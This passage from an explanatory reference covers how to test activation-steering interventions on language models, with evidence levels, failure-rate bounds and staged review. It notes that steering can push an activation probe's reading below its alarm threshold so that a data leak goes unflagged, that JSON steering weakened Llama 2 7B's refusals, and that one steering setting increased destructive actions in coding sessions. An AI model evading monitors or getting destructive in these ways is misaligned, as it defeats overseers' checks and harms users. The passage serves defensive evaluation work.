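The table below is this reference's own synthesis of the experiments and proposals, not an established standard.

| Level | What it licenses | What it does not license | What would revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Correlation only.** The feature is active when the behaviour occurs. | Research, choosing candidates for steering, and trial monitors whose alarms a person reviews | Any change to users' answers | The feature fails to predict the behaviour on new text |
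| **2. Causal effect on test prompts.** Steering changes the target behaviour, and random vectors of the same size do not. | Laboratory work, and demonstrations that tell users about the steering | Ordinary customer service | The effect disappears on fresh prompts, or the layer, strength or model changes |
| **3. Measured side effects.** Fluency, ability, refusals and other relevant behaviours stay within limits set in advance. | Low-stakes uses, such as tone, for known users whose prompts resemble the tests | Service to the general public, use with tools that can do damage, and claims about unmeasured behaviours | Someone finds a side effect beyond the limits, or an error in the tests |
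| **4. Tests under shift.** The results hold for disguised requests, long conversations and the languages and instructions expected in use. | Release to a small share of traffic, with monitoring | Full release, and claims about failures too rare for the tests to find | A new kind of attack works better with steering, or users start sending prompts unlike those tested |
| **5. Monitored limited release.** Steered conversations go no worse than unsteered ones in live use. | Gradual expansion, for the same use and the same model | Permanent approval, other uses and higher stakes | A serious incident, a rise in complaints or alarms compared with unsteered conversations, or new weights |

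Each level from the third upwards requires every level below it except level 1, which is optional because researchers can also find a good vector by its effects. The causal ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual covers only the first two levels in this table. The rest concern how broad the evidence is, and a stronger causal claim about the same prompts would not broaden it.

The evidence for one intervention can also be uneven. A company might have tested a vector in five languages but never on disguised requests. If the general public will use the service, the missing test determines the level.

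Golden Gate Claude had evidence at about level 2, which suited a 24-hour demonstration that Anthropic explained to the public. Goyal and Daumé's intervention would have reached level 3 and failed at level 4. Li and Kasneci's corrected vectors partly met level 4 because they held up against some new kinds of attack. No operator has published the results of a monitored release, so no public evidence reaches level 5.

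When a new model version means that an intervention must be tested again from the lowest level of evidence, the side effects found earlier show the operator where to look first. Before release, the operator should also write down the conditions under which the intervention will be withdrawn. Otherwise, the operator may be tempted to explain away each complaint.

### What 500 clean tests can show

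Suppose a company runs a steered model on 500 test prompts and finds no serious failures. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of 500 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^500. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

If 500 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.6%, which would mean about 6,000 failures over a million requests. It could also be zero, and 500 tests can't distinguish between the two. A rate above 0.6% would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

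| Tests with no failures | Highest failure rate left open | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | about 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |

These limits hold only if the test prompts resemble those in use. Suppose 99% of live requests do, and the other 1% come from very long conversations that nobody tested. The failure rate in that 1% could be anything, even 100%. The overall limit is then

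0.99 × 0.6% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.6%

That limit allows about 16,000 failures per million requests (1.6%), most of them in the untested 1% of requests that are long conversations. Another 10,000 ordinary requests tested without a failure would lower the limit only to about 1%, because the long conversations would still be untested. Testing about 300 long conversations without a failure would instead lower it to about 0.6%.

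The calculation also assumes that the company recognises every failure. If the reviewers notice only half, the limit doubles to 1.2%. Language models do much of this grading, so the company should check how often its grader misses a failure that a person would catch.

Choosing among many candidates weakens the result further. A vector with a true failure rate of 0.6% has about a 5% chance of getting through 500 tests without a failure. If a company separately tests 20 such vectors, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The company could then release that vector believing it is better than the others, even though its true failure rate is the same. The remedy is to choose a setting first and then test it on fresh prompts, as Raj did, and not to reuse those prompts to choose another setting if it fails.

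### Whether testing takes away the speed advantage

Steering appeals to operators partly because it lets them patch a running model quickly. If a patch first needs tens of thousands of tests, the operator might as well fine-tune the model. This is a strong objection to any rule requiring every intervention to reach level 5.

The effort of testing is a weaker argument against steering when the tests are automated. In Ong and colleagues' procedure, testing one vector against 67 behaviours takes 1,920 steered answers, which another language model scores. A company that has built these tests can reuse them for the next vector. Prompts and fine-tuned models also need testing, so only the additional tests that steering requires count against it.

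The number of tests can also depend on the stakes. If a company expects N requests and can accept k failures of a certain kind, the shortcut above gives

clean tests needed ≈ 3N ÷ k

To be confident of at most 10 failures in a million requests, the company needs about 300,000 tests without a failure, which is rarely practical. If it first releases the change for only 10,000 requests, the same limit of 10 failures requires about 3,000 tests. A company that needs to move quickly can therefore limit the release instead of skipping the tests, and the first live requests serve as further tests if someone checks them. When the worst failure is a dull joke, the company might accept 10,000 failures in a million requests and need only 300 tests.

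The company should rank tests by the harm that a missed failure could do, not only by the effort they take. Yang and colleagues saved effort by running the less demanding tests on 500 concepts and the more demanding ones on 50. That is a sensible plan for research, but the more demanding group included the jailbreak test. A company that cut tests by effort alone would therefore lose one of those most likely to reveal weakened refusals. Side-effect forecasts can suggest which behaviours to check first, but they miss too many large effects to justify skipping the rest.

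The objection still holds for urgent faults with high stakes. If a model starts to recommend dangerous doses of a medicine, the patch needs thorough testing, but there is little time for it. Blocking the affected requests or passing them to a person is a safer stopgap, because it leaves all other answers unchanged. The operator can add steering once the tests are complete. Steering's speed is therefore most useful for minor faults, such as long-winded answers, where light testing is enough.

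### Tests of the unsteered model and staged reviews

Developers often publish safety tests with a new model, but the results do not cover a steered version because they describe the model without the operator's vector. Steering towards JSON, for example, made Llama 2 7B answer harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The published results are still a useful baseline, and the operator can often rerun the same tests with steering switched on.

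The safeguards around the model may also need new tests. Suppose a probe raises an alarm when its reading of the model's activations goes above 3, and a leak of personal data normally gives a reading of 3.5. If steering lowers the reading by 1, the same leak gives 2.5 and doesn't trigger the alarm. A filter that checks only the finished text avoids this problem, although steering may produce kinds of text that the filter rarely processed before.

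OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a staged process. Models first run in sealed-off environments during research, then employees use them for practical work, and finally the company releases them more widely. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next. It relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on the model's alignment and system-level controls as access widens.

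This process is for whole frontier models, so it applies to a steering vector only by analogy. The middle stage is the most useful to copy because employees who use a steered assistant for real work hold long conversations and give it real tools, which few laboratory tests involve. Anthropic discovered only through its own staff's coding sessions that steering towards a relaxed state could increase destructive actions. But employees rarely try to misuse their own company's assistant, so this stage cannot replace tests with disguised harmful requests.

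A review also stops being valid for the live system if someone adds a steering vector afterwards. OpenAI's earlier rules offer a way to handle this. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company planned to test models it updated without full retraining, using automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews. OpenAI could also reopen an assessment when new data appeared. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly allows risk assessment to continue after release, based on monitoring and investigations of serious incidents.

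Steering fits among such updates because it involves no retraining. An operator who followed the same approach would run the automated tests after every change to a vector or its strength, and reserve in-depth review for changes that could affect refusals, factual advice or tool use.
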